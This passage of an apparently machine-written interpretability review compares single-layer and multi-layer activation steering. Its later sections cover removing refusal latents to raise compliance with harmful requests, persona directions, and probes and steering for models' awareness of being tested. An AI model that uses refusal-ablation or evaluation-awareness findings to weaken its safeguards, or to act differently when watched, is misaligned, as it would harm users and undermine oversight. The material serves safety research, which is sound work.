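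Gong and colleagues also show that measurements on the intact model can't always identify a backup, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and lack of effect when removed as a component that never matters. They therefore looked for heads whose removal had a larger effect after the main heads were removed. This separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

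Crosscoders and CLTs also learn from the intact model. If layer 14 writes a variable only after an edit has removed it, their training data don't include that write, and their decoder vectors won't show it. A variable that appears to come from a single layer could therefore survive an edit there.

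## Measured effects of edits at one layer and at several

To test how well a dictionary trained on the unedited model predicts an edit's effect, a researcher has to make the edit and measure the result. Most such experiments study ordinary behaviours, such as completing an acronym, writing in a more positive tone or calling a software tool. Some also compare edits at one layer with edits at several.

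### Predicted and measured effects

An attribution graph predicts how strongly each latent influences every later one, both directly and through other latents. Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 prompts by removing every latent in each graph, one at a time. They used constrained patching over the latent's own layer and the next two, and measured how much each later latent's activation changed relative to its original value.

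The predicted influences and measured changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean they ranked all pairs in the same order. Few pairs combined a large predicted influence with no measured effect, or the reverse. In a related test, influence over all paths predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edges alone, so effects that pass through several latents seem to matter.

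This correlation is weak evidence about whether the edits were partial. If every three-layer removal had exactly half the predicted effect, the ranking would still be perfect. Constrained patching also almost guarantees that the test will confirm direct edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of three layers arbitrary.

They also ran a stricter test. They perturbed the residual stream at one token position in both the real 18-layer model and the local replacement model, keeping attention patterns fixed. For each later layer, they compared the whole pattern of activation changes in the two models. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8.

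With a cosine of 0.8, the predicted change has three units in wrong directions for every four in the right one, and with a cosine of 0.6, the wrong part is larger than the right part. Agreement fell further with each additional layer, and the predictions were worse for the size of the change than for its direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the size errors occur because the replacement model doesn't recompute layer normalisation.

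Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) had cosine scores broadly similar to those of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). PLT errors were smaller one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLTs, errors built up slightly faster over several layers. CLTs had a large advantage in replacement score, which describes an unedited run, but that advantage mostly disappears when predicting the effects of an edit. Researchers can use either kind of transcoder to get an indication of what an edit will do in nearby layers, but they have to run the real model to learn its effect ten layers later.

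### Why zero is often not enough

Ameisen and colleagues set latents to negative multiples instead of zero, and they often had to use activations well above the usual range when adding a latent that a prompt didn't activate. Such large changes may have been needed because the edits missed some of the layers that carry the variable, or because they missed other latents.

Suppose the edited latent accounts for a share $p$ of a variable's effect, and the rest stays the same. Multiplying the latent's activation by $M$ leaves $pM + (1-p)$ of the effect, which is zero when

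$$M = -\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The multiple $M$ has to be −1 if the latent accounts for half of the effect, −3 if it accounts for a quarter, and −5 if it accounts for a sixth. These values are the same whether the missing share comes from layers outside the patched range, from similar latents that the researcher didn't edit, or from MLP output that the CLT fails to reconstruct. A large negative multiple therefore shows that the edit missed something, or that later layers compensated for it, but doesn't show where.

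Ameisen and colleagues found direct evidence of missing latents. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all of them. Removing any one "during" latent would therefore leave others with a similar effect. In the acronym example, the group of latents promoting a first letter D has six members, while the group promoting a second letter A has only one. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect of reversing that single latent partly to the group's small size. Their largest CLTs also had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku.

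To test whether missing latents or missing layers explain the need for large multiples, a researcher could keep the same latents and widen the range of layers, then keep the range fixed and add similar latents. If only the wider range brought the required multiple close to zero, the missing share would be in other layers. Ameisen and colleagues varied the range, but they used a large multiple throughout, and constrained patching can weaken the effect as the range widens. Missing latents probably explain part of the need for large multiples, but how much missing layers explain is unclear.

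A behaviour can also survive an edit because it depends on more than one variable. When the 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, one group of latents represents sport and another represents Jordan. Suppressing either group greatly reduced support for "basketball" but had much less effect on the other group. Even if an edit removed the Jordan variable at every layer, the sport latents would still provide some support for naming a sport.

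### Steering at every layer

Dictionaries can differ in how well they steer a model even when the edits cover the same layers. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compared eight kinds of dictionary on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. Their own method trains a separate dictionary for each layer so that its latents predict which latents will be active in the next layer. Training starts at the last layer and works backwards, with the last layer's dictionary learning to reproduce the model's output probabilities.

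To steer sentiment, they measured how much more active each latent was on positive sentences than on negative ones, then added a multiple of these differences to the latents while the model generated text. For truthfulness, they used the differences in activity between correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. The same multiple can have very different effects in different dictionaries, so they tuned it separately for each. In the main comparison, every method shifted the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.05 nats per token.

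The table gives results for two of the models. The sentiment score is the average shift in the probability that a classifier rates the text as positive, and the truthfulness score is the gain in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Dictionary | GPT-2 Large, sentiment | GPT-2 Large, truthfulness | Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.161 | 0.331 |
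| PLT | 0.155 | 0.332 | 0.167 | 0.374 |
| CLT | 0.170 | 0.391 | 0.181 | 0.434 |
| Crosscoder | 0.178 | 0.412 | 0.185 | 0.455 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.174 | 0.432 | 0.193 | 0.471 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.197 | 0.498 | 0.213 | 0.550 |

CLTs steered better than PLTs on both tasks in all eight models, and crosscoders did at least as well as CLTs. However, end-to-end SAEs, which have one dictionary per layer and are trained to preserve the model's final output, beat CLTs in all 16 comparisons. The sparse-to-sparse dictionaries, which are also single-layer, did best in 15 of the 16. A dictionary's training target therefore seems to matter more for steering than the number of layers each latent writes to.

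Kaneko and colleagues steered at all layers with every method, so the study compares dictionaries, not numbers of layers, and the crosscoder's lead over the SAE can't come from editing more layers. In a separate test, they zeroed latents at one layer at a time, but they measured the change in output probabilities, not in sentiment or truthfulness.

Inserting dictionaries at every layer also makes the model's predictions worse, even before any steering. In GPT-2 Large, the sparse-to-sparse dictionaries raised perplexity by 6.8%, and PLTs raised it by 11.8%. The steering scores don't include this damage, because Kaneko and colleagues measured them relative to the model with the dictionaries already in place.

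They also traced latents through GPT-2 Large by comparing each latent's decoder vector with the next layer's encoder vectors. A latent for praise, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17. At the three steps, the successor received 31%, 29% and 27% of the preceding latent's total connection strength to the next layer's roughly 20,000 latents.

Other chains changed along the way. A latent for speech split into one for what someone said, which received 22% of its connection strength, and one for who said it, which received 18%. Elsewhere, latents for attributing speech merged into one. A latent for local syntax gradually faded, as the share of connection strength going to its strongest successor fell from 17% to 7%.

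If these chains reflect the model's own features, the best place for an edit depends on their shape. Removing the speech feature before it splits could affect both branches, while removing one branch after the split would leave the other in place. Where several features merge, one edit after the merge could cover them all.

But the training method rewards latents for having predictable successors, so these chains may look tidier than the model's computation is. Some of the persistence also comes from the stream itself. When Kaneko and colleagues passed the stream on unchanged, it still explained 32% of the variance in the next layer's latent scores, compared with 59% for their trained dictionaries.

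### One behaviour, many places to push

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tested single-layer edits at many depths. They studied the 36-layer model Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained with reinforcement learning to call software tools. Each crosscoder joins the two models at one layer, rather than several layers of one model. Most of the crosscoders, including those used for the edits described here, reserve some latents for the tool-trained model alone.

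Multiplying the contribution of one such latent at layer 13 by 32 raised the share of prompts on which the model called one of the available tools by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 48 to 82). At seven of the nine layers edited separately, changing a single latent raised this share by at least 35 points. The crosscoder had no suitable latent at layers 18 and 24, which may reflect a gap in the dictionary rather than the absence of the variable from the model at those layers.

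The successful additions at seven layers suggest that later layers read the edited directions, but they don't show how many layers normally write the variable, or that each of the seven holds a seventh of it. In the earlier example, layers 5, 10 and 14 write a variable and layer 16 reads it. If later writes follow the variable, adding 1.0 just after layer 5, 10 or 14 raises layer 16's reading by 2.0, 1.25 or 1.0, respectively. If later writes don't depend on the variable, the increase is 1.0 in each case. Additions would also work at many depths if only one layer wrote the variable and the stream carried it onward.

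Adding a variable is easier than removing it, because an early removal fails if later layers rebuild the variable from other information. Shportko and colleagues only amplified the latents, so their results don't show whether removing a latent at any of the seven layers would stop the model from calling tools.

Edits at different depths may change different variables. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports edits of equal length at four depths, on questions where the researchers could change how the options encoded the answers. Edits halfway through the models mainly favoured answers with a particular meaning, while edits in later layers mainly favoured whichever answer was in a particular position among the options. Both kinds of edit can raise the score on the original questions, so researchers can tell them apart only by changing the options. In the tool-use study, the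 layer-13 latent responds mostly to the formatting around tool calls, so editing it may affect the form of the response more than the decision to use a tool.

Tool use in this model may also be unusually easy to increase. Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders with different settings and replaced the tool-trained model's activations with each crosscoder's reconstruction, without steering. All 48 replacements improved tool use, and the average success rate rose from 19% to 50%. Since imprecise copies of the activations were enough to improve tool use, it may respond to many other kinds of disturbance.

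They report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. Latents reserved for the base model had no effect, but those latents cannot write to the tool-trained model, so this result only confirms that the software worked. They also used only 40 prompts per combination of settings and did not repeat the best results on new prompts, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too large.

Other work finds that steering works best within a narrow band of layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) scans every layer of four models and selects layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 in Mistral, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. This is compatible with the tool-use result because an edit outside the best band can still be useful.

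*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the best layers for steering depend heavily on the concept, so a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when an edit at another layer would work well. A fair comparison with multi-layer steering should therefore use the best single layer for each behaviour.

### One layer compared with several

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) compared methods for making generated text less angry. Two of their baselines use contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts. One edits a single layer and the other edits three. For each method, they tried several strengths and kept the one that reduced anger most while perplexity stayed within a range they considered fluent.

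Editing three layers instead of one made little difference. On Gemma 2 2B, the average probability that a classifier assigned to anger fell by 0.046 with one layer and 0.041 with three. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 0.023 with one and 0.038 with three. Saadatinia and colleagues treat effects below 0.02 as noise, and the difference between one layer and three is smaller than that on both models. The three layers were also the last three in each model, so this version of CAA barely tests what happens when an edit covers much of the network.

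CircuitSteer edits four layers of Gemma and five of Llama, spaced throughout each model. It selects SAE latents in different layers that fire on the same texts and have decoder vectors pointing in similar directions, then adds their average decoder vector at each layer. This reduced anger by 0.135 on Gemma and 0.091 on Llama, much more than CAA did. But CircuitSteer differs from CAA in its vectors as well as in using more layers, and on Gemma a method that steers with SAE latents at one layer reduced anger by 0.081, about twice as much as three-layer CAA. For this task, choosing a good direction seems to have mattered more than adding layers.

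*First-Order Steering* (2026) compares steering at one layer with steering at all layers, using vectors derived from the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. The score is how often the model shows target behaviours such as using sophisticated language.

| Comparison | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|
| Saadatinia and colleagues, CAA, fall in anger on Gemma | 0.046 | 0.041 |
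| Saadatinia and colleagues, CAA, fall in anger on Llama | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| *First-Order Steering*, target behaviours on Qwen | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| *First-Order Steering*, target behaviours on Gemma | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| *First-Order Steering*, target behaviours on Mistral | 42.5% | 35.4% |

Only Qwen gained a lot from editing extra layers, and Mistral did worse. If single-layer edits generally left most of a variable's representation unchanged, we should expect larger and more consistent gains. But poorly chosen vectors at some layers, or an edit that is too strong overall, could cancel the benefit of changing more of the representation.

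Even the gain on Qwen is hard to interpret, because editing more layers usually also makes the edit stronger. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) uses the number of edited layers to control strength. Raising the scaling factor at a fixed set of layers soon stopped having any effect, while adding layers smoothly increased the shift in the model's activations. Any difference between editing one layer and editing thirty may therefore mostly reflect the strength of the edit.

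### Holding total strength fixed

Using the same coefficient at every layer doesn't make the edits equally strong. In a 2-billion-parameter model studied in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activation vectors had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The coefficients that worked at layer 22 applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24, and the text became incoherent. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling each edit to the activation it changes:

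$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell \rVert\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ has length 1, so $\alpha = 0.1$ always adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation. A researcher could then compare edits at one layer with edits at several while keeping the sum of the $\alpha$ values the same.

Edits that add the same total amount of a variable can have different results, depending on how later layers respond. Suppose a researcher adds 1.0 in total, either all just after layer 5 or in equal thirds after layers 5, 10 and 14, and layer 16 reads the result. A layer's gain is the amount it writes for each unit of the variable it reads.

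| Gains at layers 10 and 14 | Increase at layer 16, all added after layer 5 | Increase at layer 16, added in thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.25 (amplification) | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 0 and 0 (no response) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 and −0.5 (opposition) | 0.25 | 0.58 |

If the later layers amplify an edit, a single early edit works better than one spread over three layers, because both later layers amplify all of it. Spreading the edit works better if the later layers counteract it. Three small changes might also disrupt a real model less than one large change. So if spreading an edit works better at equal total strength, that may be because of how the model responds to edits rather than because several layers normally write the variable.

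Few studies have held total steering strength fixed while varying the number of layers. The closest is *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026), which reports that spreading the same total strength over several layers worked better than adding it at one point. The advantage appeared in the length of the generated text and in three measures of how strongly the model's activations represented the steered concept. The experiments used two small models and no standard benchmarks, and text length is a crude measure of behaviour.

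*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also keeps the total steering strength fixed. It reports that concentrating the strength in a smooth peak over part of the network worked better for honesty than spreading it evenly over all layers. How the strength is distributed can therefore matter as much as how many layers are steered.

Kaneko and colleagues' calibration would allow a better test. A researcher could tune a single edit at the best layer and a set of edits across many layers until both shifted the output probabilities by the same amount, then compare how much each changed the intended behaviour. This would also avoid counting an effect twice, because the calibration measures the combined result of all the edits. The test would need to include removal as well as addition, because only removal shows whether the model can still produce the behaviour without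 the edited variable.

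## Refusal, persona traits and other safety-relevant variables

Most of the edits compared so far changed tone, truthfulness or tool use. Among variables that bear more directly on safety, refusal has the most layer-by-layer evidence, and there is less for personas and for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Much of this evidence concerns where researchers can read a variable, which is easier to establish than where they can edit it.

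### Reading and editing

A monitor reads a variable from a model's activations without changing them, for instance to flag a harmful request. It needs only one layer where the variable can be read, whereas an edit has to reach every path by which the variable affects behaviour. In the earlier example with three writes and two readers, a monitor just after layer 10 would find most of the variable, but erasing the variable there would be too late to affect layer 8.

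A long span should therefore help a monitor, because it offers more places to read from. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, use this to decide when to steer a model towards refusal. They compare the activation at the last prompt token, $h_\ell(x)$, with a refusal direction $v_\ell$ at each of the model's $L$ layers, and average the cosine similarities:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \cos\big(h_\ell(x),\, v_\ell\big)$$

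A positive average triggers the steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, this score separated harmful requests from harmless maths problems more reliably than an existing method, which applies a threshold at layer 13 alone and flagged many of the maths problems. But the older method tests for harmful content and the new one for signs of refusal, so averaging over layers may not explain the improvement.

A variable can also be easy to read at a place where editing it has little effect. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found a direction that cleanly separated refusals from compliant responses, but steering along it produced a refusal in at most one of five cases. The direction may record a decision the model has already made by other means.

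### Two variables that look like one

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. They looked especially at harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

Activations were grouped by harmfulness at the earlier position and by refusal at the later one. Accepted harmful requests resembled refused harmful requests at the earlier position, but resembled accepted harmless requests at the later one. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) extracts the two directions from the same two positions.

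Harmfulness and refusal would be hard to tell apart without the requests on which they differ. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful requests, of which the model refuses 480, and 500 harmless ones, of which it refuses 10. The two variables then have a correlation of 0.94, although they disagree on 30 requests. At any token that carries both, using two latents instead of one would do little to reduce a crosscoder's loss. The single latent would have long decoder vectors from the middle layers to the last, and their direction would change gradually with depth. It would look like one variable spread over much of the network, although the model had used harmfulness to compute refusal.

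Steering also fails to separate the harmfulness and refusal directions if the researcher measures only refusal, because adding either one makes a model refuse more. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

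The result for the harmfulness direction is strong evidence, since a push towards refusal would have made "No" more likely. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because that direction also produced "No" when the request was harmful. It may therefore promote that word regardless of whether the model represents the request as harmful. In a discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting the words that models use to refuse.

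They also found that the harmfulness direction can differ between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. An edit to harmfulness could therefore miss some kinds of harm even if it reaches every relevant layer.

### Raising refusal at different depths

In Sarvam-30B, harm and refusal also differ in depth. Kompella and Mahajan derived a harm direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Refused and accepted requests differed most along this direction at layer 9, where their averages were about one standard deviation apart. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The change grew in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, although some of this growth may reflect longer stream vectors.

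If the model first detects harm and then uses the result to write a refusal, adding the harm direction should cause refusals at early layers but do little at layers after the result has been used. Kompella and Mahajan tested this on harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered when it should have refused. The edit turned 87% of these answers into refusals at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The fall after layer 8 fits the prediction, but they used the same coefficient at every layer, so the edit was probably weaker relative to the larger activations at layer 14, which would explain part of the fall.

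Late edits could still work when they acted on refusal instead of harmfulness. In the final layer, one block promoted refusal and the attention block opposed it. Halving the attention block's output turned 54% of wrong answers into refusals and raised perplexity by only 9%. Doubling the output of the block that promoted refusal more than doubled perplexity and degraded the text.

The harm edit also had to continue throughout the response. Kompella and Mahajan applied the model's output step to the residual stream at intermediate layers to measure the log-probability of a refusal token at each depth. After a single edit at layer 10, it rose by 1.7 nats at that layer and 0.6 at layer 14, but at the final layer it was 1.3 nats lower than without the edit. Editing several layers at once extended the effect by only one or two layers.

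Repeating the edit at every generated token worked. In the main test at layer 10, the repeated edit turned 65% of the wrong answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for random vectors of the same length, and made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests. Harmfulness seems to act partly through the reasoning the model has already written. Decoder norms can't reveal this path, and editing more layers doesn't substitute for repeating the edit at every token. This path may matter less in models that answer without reasoning first.

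### One refusal latent at one layer

Steering a single latent can raise a model's refusal rate considerably. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on three Qwen3 chat models and steered two of them. For each of these two, they chose one refusal latent, at layer 18 in the smaller model and layer 19 in the larger, and added its decoder vector at every token except the first. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused.

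| Model | Test set | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, steered | Safe, unsteered | Safe, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 59.5% | 76.0% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed set | 41.7% | 66.7% | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 40.5% | 54.9% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed set | 76.0% | 93.0% | 0.8% | 28.5% |

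The edit worked much less well on WildGuard, where the larger model still failed to refuse 45% of unsafe prompts. He and colleagues suggest that the latent captures a form of refusal that transfers unevenly between test sets. The edit may have fallen short because it missed other layers, but they steered at only one, so their results can't show this.

On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, steering with the latent raised the larger model's refusal rate by 48 points on safe prompts and 27 points on unsafe ones. The latent evidently promotes refusal largely regardless of whether the prompt is harmful, which fits the view that refusal is a separate variable downstream of harmfulness. Steering with a random latent almost eliminated refusals of unsafe prompts, which suggests that steering at this strength also disrupts the model in other ways.

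In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation for weak results. They studied harmful requests embedded in plausible tasks, and argue that strengthening refusal may not be enough while latents that support the harmful answer stay active. Their method therefore suppresses those latents and strengthens refusal latents, drawing both from a pool that covers several layers. It reduced harmful responses more than existing SAE methods did. If they are right, a competing variable can make an edit to refusal fall short, however many layers the edit covers.

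The strength a refusal edit needs depends on the layer. *Look Before You Steer* reports the smallest coefficient at which each of many latents raised refusal by ten percentage points. In Gemma 2 2B, 12% of the latents at layer 20 and 27% at layer 22 did not produce that increase at any coefficient tried. In Gemma 2 9B, the shares were 3% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. All 300 latents tested in Llama 3.1 8B produced it at both layer 15 and layer 23, but they needed coefficients of 6.1 and 6.7 on average, compared with 3.4 to 4.8 for the Gemma latents that succeeded.

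These figures suggest that refusal becomes harder to raise late in a model, but they don't measure how much harder, because all layers shared the same range of coefficients and the same coefficient applies more force where activations are longer. The comparison between model sizes is also uneven, because layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model and about halfway through the 9B one. In earlier experiments on three sizes of Llama 2, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering worked best at about 40% of the model's depth. The harm edit on Sarvam-30B worked best at about the same relative depth, at layer 8.

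### Removing refusal latents

Removing a feature is a stricter test of a single layer than adding one. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests and questions about itself, such as requests for its system prompt. At each of three layers, they removed refusal latents by zeroing the 250 SAE latents most associated with one kind of prompt. Another language model then rated how fully Gemma complied, on a scale from 0 to 5.

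| Layer edited | Rise in compliance with harmful requests, harmful-request latents removed | Rise in compliance with questions about the model, latents for those questions removed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Removal at layer 9 had almost no effect. It should have been at least as effective as the later removals if layer 9 already held everything the model needed to refuse harmful requests and later layers only relayed or amplified it. The variable may form after layer 9, or later layers may rebuild it from the words of the request. The layer-9 SAE may also represent it poorly.

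Even with the edit at layer 20, Gemma refused 55% of the harmful requests, down from 100%. The edit clearly removed only part of the refusal behavior, and the rest could depend on other layers or on latents outside the 250. The estimates are also imprecise because each is based on only 10 to 20 prompts. The 95% interval for the 0.85 in the table is 0.30 to 1.50.

Khindkar and Povarova take the different layer profiles as evidence that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of refusal. However, removing the latents for harmful requests at layer 20 barely affected compliance with questions about the model, while removing those at layer 31 raised it by 0.65, which is partial evidence for a shared mechanism. This would make sense if the model identified the two kinds of request separately at earlier layers but used some of the same machinery to produce refusals at later ones.

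They also added the direction for harmful requests at layer 20 to prompts asking about the model. Gemma mostly kept refusing, but its references to danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random vectors produced at most 2.2. The direction therefore affects how the model refuses as well as whether it does. They tried this edit at four layers, and the text stayed coherent at every strength only at layer 20.

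For harmful requests, then, the evidence favours a chain in which one variable represents harm and a later one produces refusal. The second variable may involve several layers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracks refusal-linked transcoder latents in a Gemma 2 model, one in each layer from 18 to 24. They were almost inactive while the model continued a harmful answer, but inserting the tokens that normally open the model's turn activated all of them. Since transcoders describe what MLPs write, these layers probably don't just pass the signal along unchanged. They could be amplifying it or computing it jointly, and distinguishing the two would require blocking the signal passed between them.

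### Personas

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a more direct reason to edit several layers. It describes a direction that runs between a model's default Assistant persona and other characters it can adopt. In Qwen 3 32B, the further a role had moved the model from the Assistant end, the more often the model answered a later harmful question. The relationship was moderate, partly because "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant. A monitor based on this axis can therefore detect a change of persona without showing whether the new one is dangerous.

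To keep models near the Assistant end, the researchers used activation capping, which changes an activation only if its component along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and the threshold is 10, the formula adds 6 to a component of 4 and nothing to a component of 12. The researchers found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. These settings reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability.

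Capping is better evidence about partial edits than adding a fixed vector at each layer, because it mostly avoids counting an effect twice. For example, suppose the threshold is 10 at every layer and a cap at layer 46 raises the component from 4 to 10. If later layers only relay the persona, capping at the next seven layers has no effect. If each of those layers writes −1 along the axis, the component falls to 3 by layer 53 unless it is capped at every layer, which holds it at 10.

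The need for several caps therefore suggests that later layers write the persona from information that the first cap didn't change. That information probably comes from the conversation itself. In the same study, the latest user message predicted the model's position on the axis well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variance, but predicted the change from its previous position poorly. This is consistent with the model recomputing its persona from each new user message.

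There are other possible explanations. For example, each layer has its own axis, so a later cap may act on a part of the persona that the first cap didn't affect. The sweep over settings also started at four adjacent layers for Qwen and eight for Llama, so it doesn't measure how much less effective capping a single layer is. The chosen setting for each model used the middle of three widths, so the widest range of layers wasn't the best.

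*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives another indication that later layers do more than relay a persona. It describes steering SAE latents at layers 9, 17 and 22 and tracking the effect along a similar axis. The effect did not grow or fade steadily with depth, and it developed differently depending on the steered layer. If later layers only relayed the persona, they would have passed on the same shift each time.

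The evidence leans towards several layers writing the Assistant persona, at least partly from separate information. An edit at a single layer is most likely to have only a partial effect in this case. But the axis measures how Assistant-like a model is overall, and a narrower trait, such as a tendency to flatter users, could behave differently.

### Deception and awareness of being tested

In the honesty experiment mentioned earlier, steering concentrated around a peak worked better than steering spread evenly across layers. This is relevant to deception, but it doesn't favour any of the four mechanisms, because well-placed steering can work under all of them. Removing a deception-related direction at one layer and then at several would be more informative, provided the researcher also checked whether the model still behaved deceptively.

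In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained probes at each layer of several dozen open models to distinguish test-like prompts from ordinary use. The layer where the probes worked best was at a median of 46% of the model's depth. Its position varied widely, though, and in 15 of the 36 model versions they list, it was in the second half.

Probe performance depended heavily on the layer. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model, the best probe scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The average over all layers was 0.51, so a monitor at an arbitrary layer would have been little better than guessing.

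A probe's ability to read the variable also didn't show that the model used it. When Nayan and colleagues reworded the prompts, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at judging whether it was under oversight fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A different probe, trained on the original wording, still scored at least 0.98 on the reworded prompts.

Their steering results appear to support multi-layer edits. Steering at one layer in three models changed their ability to tell tests from ordinary use by at most 0.017 on the same scale. Steering Llama 3.1 8B at layers 4, 9 and 15 lowered its score by 0.123, from 0.676 to 0.552, while random vectors changed it by 0.009. Steering these three layers towards "test" also made the model comply with harmful requests more often, by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "ordinary use" reduced compliance by the same amount. Nayan and colleagues conclude that changing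 behaviour requires a strong intervention spread across layers.

The effect of an edit's total strength is hard to separate here from the effect of spreading it across layers. The single-layer edits used coefficients of up to 1.2, while the three-layer edit used 0.8 at each layer, or 2.4 in total. The two kinds of edit were also made on different models. The variable might be written at one layer and carried forward, so that a stronger edit at a single layer would have worked, or several layers might each write part of it. A researcher could test this by steering Llama 3.1 8B at each of the three layers separately with a coefficient of 2.4, then comparing the results with the three-layer edit.
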